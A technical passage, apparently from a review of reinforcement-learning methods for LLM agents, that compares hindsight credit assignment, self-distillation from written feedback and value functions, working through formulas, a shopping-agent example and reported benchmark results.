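$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h(a \mid s, R)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R\right].$$

The average includes attempts that continue from $s$ with any action the policy might choose, not just $a$. In the example, half the attempts succeed and each success contributes 1.2, so the average is 0.6. One attempt can therefore improve the estimates for actions the agent didn't take. This helped in a test where the agent rarely chose a shortcut to the goal, so ordinary sampling had few examples of it.

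The other formula averages only over attempts in which the agent did take $a$:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, R)}\right) R \;\middle|\; a\right]$$

Here the bracket is 1 − 1/1.2 = 1/6 in a success, and 60% of these attempts succeed, so the result is again 0.1.

Both formulas are exact if $h$ is exact. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a model of $h$ alongside the policy on small test problems with a few actions. A language-model agent's action is a string of text that may never occur twice, so $h$ is much harder to learn.

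### HCAPO: the policy scores its own actions

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained model of $h$ with a prompt. For each turn of a finished attempt, its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and computes how likely the policy would be to write the same action again. The model generates no new text, so this step takes only about 8% of training time.

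The probability of a whole action is the product of its token probabilities, which makes long actions look very unlikely. HCAPO therefore averages the log-probabilities over the action's $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$:

$$p_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{cL} \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_j \mid y_{<j}, s_t, \text{outcome})\right), \qquad c = 5$$

The constant $c$ moves all scores closer to 1. The trainer divides each score by the average score $\bar p$ of the attempt's turns and limits the result to a narrow range:

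$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{p_t}{\bar p},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\right)$$

It then multiplies this ratio by the final reward, discounted by 5% for every turn between the action and the end of the attempt. This gives a hindsight value $H_t = \rho_t\, 0.95^{\,T-t} R$, where $T$ is the last turn. The advantage combines this value with the GRPO advantage:

$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \omega\, \frac{H_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \omega = 1$$

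The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the hindsight values of the whole group of attempts. Finally, a mask sets the second term to zero when it is negative and the attempt succeeded, which Tan and colleagues call a "do-no-harm" rule.

In the shopping example, suppose the four turns score 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Dividing each score by their mean, 0.75, gives ratios of 1.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.2, and clipping raises the 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose also that there is no discounting, every attempt has four turns, and each turn of the other successful attempt has a ratio of 1. The hindsight term is then +1.27 for the good turns, +0.52 for the wrong click and −0.98 for every turn of the two failures. Adding the GRPO advantage, +1 for successful attempts and −1 for failures, gives totals of +2.27, +1.52 and −1.98.

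HCAPO still reinforces the wrong click, about two thirds as strongly as the good turns. This distinguishes them more clearly than CriticSearch's labels did, but the mask prevents negative advantages in successful attempts. HCAPO can therefore withhold extra credit from a mistake that didn't prevent success, but it can't directly discourage the mistake.

### Where HCAPO departs from the formula

The hindsight ratio divides by the action's own prior probability, whereas HCAPO divides by the average score of the actions in the attempt. Tan and colleagues justify this by correctly noting that an action's prior probability equals its hindsight probability averaged over all possible outcomes. But HCAPO averages over different actions, taken in different situations, with one outcome, so the two averages need not be close.

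The shopping attempt shows what gets lost. The prior probabilities below are invented, but they are consistent with the hindsight scores and chances of success given earlier.

| Turn | Probability before | With outcome known | Exact ratio | HCAPO, unclipped | HCAPO, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Opens the wrong item | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Opens the right item | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
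| Buys it | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

HCAPO correctly gives the wrong click the lowest ratio, but it doesn't distinguish the decisive click from a routine search. It can also give a ratio below 1 to an action that made success more likely. Suppose the agent had started with an unusual search query that had a prior probability of 0.05 and a hindsight probability of 0.08. The exact ratio would be 1.6, because the query raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. If the other three scores stayed the same, the attempt's average would be 0.545, and HCAPO's ratio for the query before clipping would be about 0.15, well below the wrong click's 0.55. This happens because HCAPO's ratio partly measures how predictable an action is even without knowing the outcome.

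A smaller discrepancy comes from multiplying the ratio by the reward of the same attempt in which the agent took the action. The formula averages this product over all the actions the policy might take. For an action with a 0.6 chance of success, averaging only over attempts that contain it would give 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 instead of 0.6, even if the ratio were exact. This exaggerates the differences between actions in a situation but keeps the actions in the right order.

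Failed attempts are a bigger problem, because a reward of 0 makes the hindsight value 0 at every turn, whatever the scores. In the example, a flawless search at the start of a failed attempt gets −1.98, the same as the mistake that caused the failure. If the whole group fails, every value is 0 and the method provides no signal. The ratio from Bayes' rule is still informative after a failure. The action with a 0.6 chance of success has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when the known outcome is failure, so it is less common among failures than among attempts generally. That is evidence in its favour, but multiplying by a reward of 0 discards it.

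### Redundant actions and shorter attempts

Tan and colleagues report that HCAPO makes agents more concise. On WebShop, agents trained with GRPO continue to take about 7.8 turns per attempt, while those trained with HCAPO settle at about 5.8. The share of redundant actions, which the paper defines as those with a hindsight score of at most 0.9 when computed with $c = 1$, also falls steadily during training.

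The second result is weak evidence because the critic's own score defines redundancy. Training usually makes a policy more certain of its actions, and this alone can raise an action's score, whether or not the action is useful.

Attempt length doesn't depend on the critic's judgment, but discounting could also explain the improvement. HCAPO's hindsight term discounts the reward, whereas the GRPO advantage doesn't. The first turn keeps 77% of the reward in a six-turn success and 70% in an eight-turn success, so HCAPO would favour shorter attempts even if every ratio were 1. Tan and colleagues vary the weight $\omega$ and find that higher values work better on ALFWorld, but raising $\omega$ increases the influence of both the ratios and the discounting. A run with every ratio set to 1 would isolate the effect of discounting.

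They also found that the scores undervalue preparatory steps. In ALFWorld, the model easily identified cleaning an object as useful when the task was to clean it, but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the sink or opening a cabinet first. As an optional fix, they average each turn's hindsight value with the next turn's. This helped the 7B agent substantially but made almost no difference to the 1.5B agent.

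### RICL: the change in probability after written feedback

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares an action's probability before and after the policy receives written feedback. A second language model reads what happened from a given turn onwards and writes feedback on what the agent should have done at that turn. The trainer adds this feedback to the policy's prompt and computes the new probability of every possible action. Actions that become more likely get a positive advantage.

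The calculation reverses a standard result in reinforcement learning. If a trainer improves a policy $\pi_0$ while penalizing it for moving too far, the best new policy $\pi'$ is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(A/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. RICL treats the policy with feedback as $\pi'$ and solves for the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right)$$

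The term $\log Z(s)$ is the same for every action in a situation. Suppose the agent goes left or right with equal probability, and feedback changes the probabilities to 80% and 20%. The log-ratios of new to old probability are 0.47 and −0.92. Advantages must average to zero under the original policy, so $\log Z$ is 0.22. With $\beta = 1$, the advantages are +0.69 and −0.69.

This avoids both of HCAPO's main problems. It compares each action with its own prior probability, and it can learn from failures, because feedback on a failed attempt still makes some actions more likely than others.

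The paper proves that for any two policies, there is some reward function under which the log-ratio is proportional to an advantage. This holds even when the feedback is bad, but the reward function is then not the one the task uses. The proof therefore doesn't show that the estimates are right for the task, which has to be tested by experiment.

The main test used a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right, where the researchers could calculate every advantage exactly. RICL needed about 10 attempts to match the accuracy that averaging rewards reached with about 1,000, though it may have helped that language models already know that keys open doors. In a separate test on the grid-world benchmark BabyAI, Llama-3.1-8B chose the expert's action 7.2 percentage points more often with feedback on the same attempt than with feedback from a different one. This result supports writing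 separate advice for each situation.

The method also has to list every possible action to compute $Z$. This is easy when an agent chooses among a few moves on a grid but impossible when it writes free text. The paper suggests sampling actions instead, but leaves this for future work.

### RELACE: scoring the same action twice

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) applies the before-and-after comparison to free text by scoring only the action the agent took. The policy scores that action once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that includes the final observation. RELACE divides the second score by the first, since an action can look likely in hindsight merely because it was likely all along. It then divides this ratio by its average over the attempt and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.

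With the probabilities in the table above, dividing the exact ratios by their average gives 0.70, 0.42, 2.10 and 0.78. Clipping lowers the decisive click's value to 1.2 and raises the other three to 0.8. RELACE still singles out the turn that mattered most, but it no longer distinguishes the wrong click from the neutral search.

RELACE's other change is meant to help with such cases. HCAPO compares a turn's hindsight value with those of turns in unrelated situations. RELACE follows GiGPO and compares it only with those of turns that start from nearly the same observation, so it compares the wrong click with what other attempts did on the same results page. But RELACE keeps HCAPO's mask and still multiplies by the reward, so every hindsight value in an attempt with zero reward is zero, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge.

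In the WebShop test, the full method reached 79.4% success, compared with 75.8% for a version without the original score. This suggests the division helps, though it may not explain the whole difference, because the simpler version also appears to use the raw hindsight scores without averaging or clipping.

Discounting also complicates the comparison with GiGPO. RELACE multiplies the reward by 0.6 for every turn of delay, whereas the GiGPO baseline uses 0.95. If two successful attempts pass through the same page and one finishes a turn sooner, the faster one gets at least 0.8 before smoothing, while the slower one gets at most 0.72 on the same scale. The hindsight weights can't reverse that order, so much of the credit reflects speed.

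The prompted scores also don't seem to be true hindsight probabilities. On average, learning the real outcome should make the actions that led to it look more likely. But in the training logs, the mean hindsight score over the first 50 steps was 0.28, while the action score, apparently the score with the original prompt, averaged 0.92. This is probably because the hindsight prompt replaces the shopping task with an instruction to reach a particular page, which makes the agent's original reasoning look out of place. Dividing by the attempt's average removes the part of this drop that all turns share, but not differences between turns. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say their weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution", which seems right.

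### Training a model to fill in the missing action

Lu and colleagues train a separate hindsight model instead of prompting the policy. HISR, their method based on sub-goals, hides one action in a recorded trajectory and trains the model to recover it from everything before and after. To measure the action's importance, HISR divides the probability this model gives each token by the policy's probability for that token, then averages over the action's tokens.

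HISR groups the turns that serve one sub-goal into a segment, adds up their importance, and multiplies the total by the sub-goal's reward. Lu and colleagues argue that single turns are often too small a unit, because picking up a bowl may require opening the fridge first, and neither turn makes much sense alone. More than half of the segments in their ALFWorld data span several turns. The importance scores also correct a bias in the reward model, which gave about two thirds of the reward to late segments, mostly because they were close to the end. Removing the scores lowered success by 3.0 to 5.4 points on the three benchmarks.

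Adding the scores creates another bias, because longer segments get larger totals. In all five of Lu and colleagues' worked cases, every segment with several turns has a higher importance score than every segment with just one.

The hindsight model is also given the environment's replies, which often reveal the actions that caused them, so it can infer an action even if that action wasn't useful. In one of the five cases, the agent has to cool a pot and starts by checking the toaster, where it finds nothing. This wasted trip has an importance of 0.209 per turn, the highest in the attempt, compared with 0.136 per turn for the three turns in which the agent takes the pot to the fridge, cools it and heads back. This is probably because the next reply mentions the toaster, which makes the trip easy to guess afterwards, although it was only one of many options beforehand. Conditioning on success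 alone, as in the Bayes derivation above, avoids this problem.

### GraphHCA: counting successes instead

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid estimating hindsight probabilities altogether. They assume that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. The chance of success after action $a$ is then just the chance of success from the next state, $s'$, so

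$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s')}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

GraphHCA estimates these chances by combining all attempts at a task into one graph, in which identical states share a node. Suppose eight shopping attempts reach the same results page. Four open the right item, and three of those succeed. The other four open the wrong item. One of them then finds the right item and succeeds, and three fail. The right item's page has five visits and four successes, so its chance of success is 0.8. One in four visits to the wrong item's page leads to the right item's page, so its chance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Half the attempts open each item, so the results page's chance is the average, 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.6 for opening the right item and 0.4 for opening the wrong one.

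The attempt that opened the right item but still failed also gets the 1.6 for that click, because other attempts show that the click was a good move. GraphHCA can therefore reward useful turns in failed attempts, which HCAPO can't do. If every attempt fails, though, GraphHCA has no successes to count and gives no signal either.

The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio, standardized among actions taken from the same state and added to the GRPO advantage. A discount of 5% per turn penalizes detours and ensures that the calculation has a unique solution even if agents return to earlier states. A minimum probability of 0.01 keeps the logarithm finite. GraphHCA also averages over everything the agents did after reaching a state, so a state from which they usually fail doesn't count as good just because one of them succeeded. When Zhu and colleagues used the best observed continuation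 instead, ALFWorld success fell from 95.7% to 90.1% for the 1.5B model.

The method needs no extra pass through a language model, but it depends on different attempts reaching the same states. If only one attempt visits a state, the action taken there gets no credit of its own. Zhu and colleagues tested GraphHCA on ALFWorld, WebShop and the puzzle game Sokoban, where different attempts return to the same rooms, pages and board positions. A coding agent's attempts may never reach the same state if each one edits files differently.

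The derivation also shows how close hindsight credit can be to a value function. Zhu and colleagues point out that when the reward is 1 or 0, the chance of success from a state is the policy's value function. Under their assumptions, a perfect hindsight critic that knows only whether the attempt succeeded would therefore add nothing to a perfect value function. In the shopping example, the exact ratios 1, 0.6, 3 and 1.11 are the chance of success after each turn divided by the chance before it. In practice, the choice between a hindsight critic and a value function therefore depends on which is easier to estimate from the attempts available.

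## Critics that write corrections instead of scores

A grade can mark a turn as a mistake, but it doesn't identify the right move. If the shopping agent gets a low grade for opening the wrong item, it still has to open the right one in another attempt, and get a higher grade for it, before training favours that choice. A written correction such as "this kettle is blue, so open the second result" gives it the right move. A correction can also help when every attempt at a task fails and GRPO has no successful attempt to compare with the others.

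Two systems from 2023 already used written criticism. In *Reflexion*, the agent writes a reflection after each attempt and reads its stored reflections before the next one. Its weights never change. *Retroformer* trains the model that writes the reflections, but not the acting agent. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, point out that both agents still need the reflections in their prompts. More recent methods use the written feedback to train the agent itself, so it can then act without the feedback.

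### SDPO: imitating the model that has read the feedback

Most of these methods build on self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced for single answers to questions. One training step works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$.
2. The trainer collects feedback $f$. This can be the environment's output, such as an error message, a correct answer from another attempt at the same question, or both.
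3. The trainer adds $f$ to the prompt and runs the model over the original answer again. The model writes nothing new, but at every position it gives new probabilities for the next token.
4. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the feedback move towards its probabilities with it.

The model that has read the feedback is called the teacher, and the one that hasn't is the student. The loss measures how far apart they are:

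$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here $t$ counts tokens, and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$ is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during the update. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

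Hübotter and colleagues show that minimizing this loss amounts to a policy gradient in which every possible next token $\hat y$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(\hat y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is the log-ratio that RICL uses for moves on a grid, applied to each token of free text. The next table uses invented probabilities for the shopping agent on the results page and treats each action as a single token. The last two columns show how scoring the wrong click −1 and using SDPO each push the actions' logits, the raw numbers the model converts into probabilities.

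| Action | Probability before | With feedback | Advantage | Push from the score | Push from SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong item | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Opens the right item | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Does something else | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | +0.20 | −0.01 |

Training with a score and training with SDPO reduce the probability of the wrong click by about the same amount. The score raises the probability of the alternatives, including the useless ones, in proportion to how likely they already were. SDPO gives nearly all of the increase to the right item, even though the agent didn't choose it.

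On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. The model trained on the same problems, with feedback from a random half of the tests, so the scores don't measure performance on new problems. SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less, when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages into one number per answer, so part of the gain came from the content of the feedback rather than from finer credit assignment. After 60 steps, the model scored 39.9% with only environment output as feedback, 42.6% with only a correct answer, and 48.3% with both.

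The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank with smaller Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from execution feedback on KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors. SDPO scored 26.3% with the feedback and 30.4% without it, but the three runs with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6%, so the drop may be due to chance. The paper's explanation is that KernelBench already rewards every improvement in speed, so feedback has less to add.

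### Why agents are harder to teach this way

Applying SDPO directly to agents has gone badly. In *What and When to Distill*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with SDPO and got success rates of 33.3% on ALFWorld and 0% on WebShop, compared with 75.3% and 64.1% with GRPO. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had milder results in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*. SDPO raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 27.2% to 30.4% on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, where a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Adding the true answer and a success or failure label to the feedback lowered the success rate to 22.5%.

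Guo and colleagues also tested the teacher by letting it act with the feedback in its prompt. After training by self-distillation alone, the teacher solved 30.1% of the tasks and the student 29.4%, so the student had almost nothing to learn from the teacher. When they also trained the model to predict the environment's replies, the teacher rose to 46.7% and the student to 38.7%. GRPO, which unlike this method needs a reward, reached 33.3%. The feedback had contained useful information, but the model couldn't use it until it had learned how the environment responds to actions.

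### HINT-SD: corrections only where the agent went wrong

Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-SD*, attribute the problem to where the feedback is placed. In a failed attempt, they argue, most turns are either fine or consequences of an earlier mistake. A tool call can return a plausible result and still rest on an assumption that causes trouble several turns later. If the trainer corrects only the turn where the trouble appears, the original mistake remains. Training on the whole attempt doesn't solve this, because a corrected agent would never have reached the situations that follow the mistake, and the teacher's probabilities there are poor targets.

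HINT-SD therefore has the policy read the complete failed attempt and list up to three turns that contributed to the failure. For each, it writes what went wrong and what the agent should have done. On BFCL v3, a benchmark of multi-turn function calling, it picked 765 turns from 631 failures, about 1.2 per attempt. The trainer inserts each correction $f_i$ just before the turn it concerns and applies SDPO's loss to the tokens of that action alone:

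$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i \in I} \sum_{l} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i, a_i^{<l}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i, f_i, a_i^{<l})\big]\Big)$$

$I$ is the set of selected turns, $h_i$ is the history before turn $i$, and $a_i^{<l}$ is the action's tokens before the $l$-th. Successful attempts and unselected turns contribute nothing to the loss.

Yeo and colleagues compared this with OpenClaw-RL, which derives a score and a hint for every turn from the reply that follows it. They used each method to train Qwen3-4B with four attempts per task and averaged the scores over four test runs.

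| Method | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.9 | 6.0 |
| GRPO | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| SDPO on whole failed attempts | 30.8 | 9.7 |
| OpenClaw-RL, every turn | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| HINT-SD, first faulty turn only | 36.3 | 16.5 |
| HINT-SD, up to three turns | 41.9 | 18.5 |

HINT-SD beats OpenClaw-RL by 13.6 and 10.8 points, and each training step takes less than half as long. OpenClaw-RL trains on every turn and bases its hints only on the next reply, whereas HINT-SD selects turns and reads the whole attempt. Either difference, or both, could explain the gap.

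Another experiment, by Yeo and colleagues, isolates the effect of placement better. For each failed attempt, they took a single correction and gave it to the untrained agent either at the start of a fresh attempt or just before the faulty turn, after replaying everything up to that point. Compared with the same runs without feedback, success on BFCL v3 rose by 2.7 points when the correction came at the start and 8.7 points when it came just before the faulty turn. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points. Since the wording was identical, the difference came from timing. The experiment measured how much the correction helps the teacher, but not how much the student learns.

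Corrections also worked better than raw feedback. Replacing them with the environment's output lowered the scores to 36.3% and 15.9%, while corrections from the larger GPT-5.4-mini raised them to 48.6% and 20.8%. The AppWorld scores are low, and Pu and colleagues' critic-free agent did far better with a larger model and eight times as many attempts per task. HINT-SD's advantage may be largest when the agent gets few attempts per task.

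### SERL: the reward sets the direction, the feedback sets the weight

Li and colleagues take a more cautious approach. Their method, SERL, keeps the GRPO advantage $A$ and uses the teacher only to make it larger or smaller. If $\Delta$ is the teacher's log-probability for a token minus the student's, the new advantage is

$$\tilde A = A\,\big[(1-\alpha) + \alpha w\big], \qquad w = \mathrm{clip}\big(e^{\,\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,\Delta},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\big).$$

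The strength $\alpha$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over 50 training steps. The adjustment applies only to the tokens of the action, such as a click or a search, not to the reasoning before it.

In the earlier example, feedback lowers the probability of the wrong click from 0.5 to 0.1. In a successful attempt with $A = +1$, the wrong click's weight is clipped to 0.8 and its advantage becomes +0.9, while the right click gets +1.1. In a failed attempt with $A = -1$, the wrong click gets −1.1 and the right one −0.9. As with CriticSearch and HCAPO, training still reinforces a mistake that didn't prevent success, but misleading feedback can't turn a reward into a penalty. SERL makes one exception by adding a second loss that pulls the action tokens towards the teacher whatever the reward.

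The paper also compares what the teacher should read. It defines five sources of feedback:

- the environment's immediate response to the action
- the next observation, which describes the resulting state more fully
- the rest of the attempt
- a successful attempt at the same task
- the current attempt up to and including the action

Li and colleagues tested the last of these by having another language model read the attempt and write a short judgment for the teacher.

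| What the teacher reads | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (GRPO) | 75.3 | 64.1 |
| Immediate response | 90.0 | 80.1 |
| Next observation | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Rest of the attempt | 83.1 | 76.6 |
| Immediate response and a successful attempt | 90.4 | 81.3 |
| Both of these and the rest of the attempt | 76.1 | 77.0 |
| Judgment written by Kimi-K2.6 | 86.7 | 78.1 |
| Judgment written by Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4 | 69.2 |

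Using only the immediate response as hindsight worked better than using the whole remainder of the attempt, and adding that remainder to the best combination lowered the ALFWorld score by 14 points. Li and colleagues suggest that later events have many causes, so a teacher given them can't separate the ones the current action caused. The table has no error ranges, so differences of a point or two mean little.

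Even the written judgments from the much stronger Kimi model did slightly worse than the raw response. This may not contradict HINT-SD, which ties each correction to a turn, because the judge writes one summary of the whole attempt. Yeo and colleagues' placement test suggests that a correction loses much of its value when it comes at the wrong moment.

### Training a model on its own explanations

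Light and colleagues drop the teacher altogether. In retrospection-only fine-tuning (ROFT), the model learns to write explanations of its attempts, and nothing in the loss concerns its actions. Qwen3.5-4B first tries to fix a software problem. It then reads the task, a shortened record of the attempt, its final patch and the test results, and writes four short explanations. The prompt asks for a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if one is needed, and the situations in which the lesson applies. The trainer fine-tunes the same model to predict these texts:

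$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(c,e)} \sum_j \log \pi_\theta(e_j \mid c, e_{<j})$$

Here $c$ is everything the model read, $e$ is an explanation, and $N$ is the total number of explanation tokens. Explanations of successes and failures count equally, and nobody checks whether they are right. The updated model then makes new attempts without any explanation in its prompt.

The training set has 767 problems from SWE-rebench, a collection of real repository issues. Light and colleagues kept only problems that the untrained model solved at least once and failed at least once in three tries, because GRPO needs variation in outcomes. Each update uses 64 attempts and up to 256 explanations. After 20 updates with ROFT, the model solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 44.2% before training and 48.0% after 40 updates with GRPO. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the model solved 23.9%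 before training and 25.3% with GRPO. ROFT's score on Pro is 26.8% in the paper's abstract but 29.0% (212 of 731 problems) in its detailed results.

ROFT beat GRPO by six of the 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A control model fine-tuned on its own attempts, both good and bad, without explanations reached 47.0%. More than half of ROFT's improvement might therefore come from fine-tuning on any text the model wrote about these problems, and the explanations added at most 11 solved problems.

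In another run, Light and colleagues gave the model the record of its attempt and its patch but not the final test results, and it again solved 246 of 500 problems. The record still included any tests the agent had run itself, which often show whether a fix works. So ROFT may not need a grader during training, although the selection of the 767 problems depended on one.

There is some evidence that the explanations assign credit to individual turns. GPT-6 Astra labelled the turns of 254 recorded attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, ROFT had made 32.4% of the correct turns more likely, compared with 21.2% of the incorrect ones. For GRPO, the figures were nearly equal, at 44.1% and 45.3%. Unlike GRPO, ROFT can also learn from a problem when every attempt fails. For each of two problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts, 40 updates on that problem alone raised its success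 rate, to 1.75% on one and 3.29% on the other.

### Every turn or selected turns

*Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of feedback placement, because it keeps the feedback the same and changes only how much weight each turn gets. Its method weights each turn in proportion to how much the environment's response changes the model's token probabilities at that turn. Three equally long turns with average changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the average weight stays at 1. With Qwen3-1.7B, this beat equal weights on all four measures from WebShop and ALFWorld. The weighting therefore affects performance even when every turn gets some feedback. Zheng and colleagues caution that a large change in probability doesn't prove that the turn caused the outcome.

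Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AHEAD*, combine the two kinds of placement. In failed attempts, their teacher reads the environment's reply at every turn, and at turns that Claude Opus 4.7 identifies as errors it also reads a written correction. The result adjusts the GRPO advantage much as SERL does. Removing one component at a time gives these success rates for models with 1.7, 3 and 7 billion parameters:

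| Feedback | ALFWorld 1.7B | ALFWorld 3B | ALFWorld 7B | WebShop 1.7B | WebShop 3B | WebShop 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies on every turn | 53.1 | 73.4 | 87.5 | 63.3 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Corrections on error turns | 59.4 | 81.2 | 89.8 | 67.2 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Both | 67.2 | 87.5 | 94.5 | 64.8 | 73.4 | 83.6 |

Corrections on a few turns beat replies on every turn in five of the six columns, and combining the two is best in five. The replies take no extra work to produce, so there is little reason to leave them out. However, the comparison favors the corrections unfairly because they contain the knowledge of a far stronger model. Showing that selecting turns is better in itself would require a test with corrections of the same quality on every turn. The effects are also surprisingly large, since the feedback can change an advantage by at most 10% and has no influence after the first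 50 of 150 steps. Each score comes from 128 test tasks, so differences of a few points could be chance.

Selecting too few turns also hurts performance. When Jin and colleagues allowed only one error turn per attempt, the 3B model's success rate on WebShop fell from 73.4% to 47.7%. HINT-SD lost 5.6 points on BFCL v3 when it corrected only the first faulty turn. Failed attempts often contain several mistakes, and an agent that learns to avoid the first may still make the others.

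## Value functions trained on the agent's own attempts

Grades and written corrections draw on what a language model already knows, while a value function learns from the rewards earned by the policy in training. Its defenders think this is the right source because the harm a mistake does depends on what the agent usually does next. Opening the wrong item does little harm if the agent usually notices and goes back, but a lot if it usually buys whatever is on the page.

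*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. The researchers stopped Qwen3-8B-Base partway through its solutions to maths problems and had it finish each one several times to estimate how often it succeeded from that point. They then asked GPT-5 to predict those success rates from the partial solutions. Its mean squared error was 0.129, a typical miss of about 36 percentage points, even though the prompt included Qwen's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained on real outcomes had an error of 0.051, or about 23 points. GPT-5 is much better at maths than Qwen, but it had no information about how Qwen tends to fail. It was also given only the partial solutions, so the test doesn't cover graders that are told how an attempt ended.

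A value function can also learn from one attempt per task, whereas GRPO needs several, and each additional attempt helps less. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison calculate in *Le Critique* (2026) that on a task the agent solves half the time, going from eight attempts to 16 reduces the typical error of GRPO's baseline from 0.19 to 0.13. Repeated attempts take a lot of computing resources when each needs its own software container. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026), a project on coding agents, chose a value function partly for this reason, but cautions that the choice isn't evidence against GRPO in general.

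### The training target

The value function in PPO usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new output layer that produces one number instead of the next token. The simplest way to train it is to label every point in an attempt with the final reward $R$ and minimize the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the value function's weights. When the shopping agent succeeds, the target is 1 on every page it visited, including the wrong item's page. That label is misleading by itself, but other attempts reach the same page and fail. If three in ten attempts succeed from there, the prediction with the smallest total error is 0.3, which is the true chance. An agent seldom sees exactly the same text twice, so in practice the accuracy of the predictions is limited by how well the model generalizes from similar situations.

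### One-step errors and lambda

To turn predictions into credit, the trainer looks at how they change from one turn to the next. The one-step error, also called the temporal-difference error, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero on every turn except the last, when it equals $R$. No further prediction follows the last turn. The discount $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models. A positive error means the turn went better than the value function predicted.

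Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the standard method in PPO, adds up the errors from turn $t$ onwards. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the value function predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 before the four turns of the successful shopping attempt.

| Turn | Prediction before | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.5 | Credit, λ = 1 |
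|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.13 | +0.5 |
| Opens the wrong item | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.05 | +0.4 |
| Opens the right item | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Buys it | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each turn's credit is only the change in the prediction after that turn. This is full bootstrapping, where the value function's next prediction replaces the reward that the agent went on to earn. The wrong click correctly gets −0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the predictions in between cancel out and the credit is $R - V(s_t)$. Since no prediction exceeds 1, no turn in a successful attempt can get negative credit, and the wrong click gets +0.4. In this attempt, the wrong click gets negative credit only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.41.

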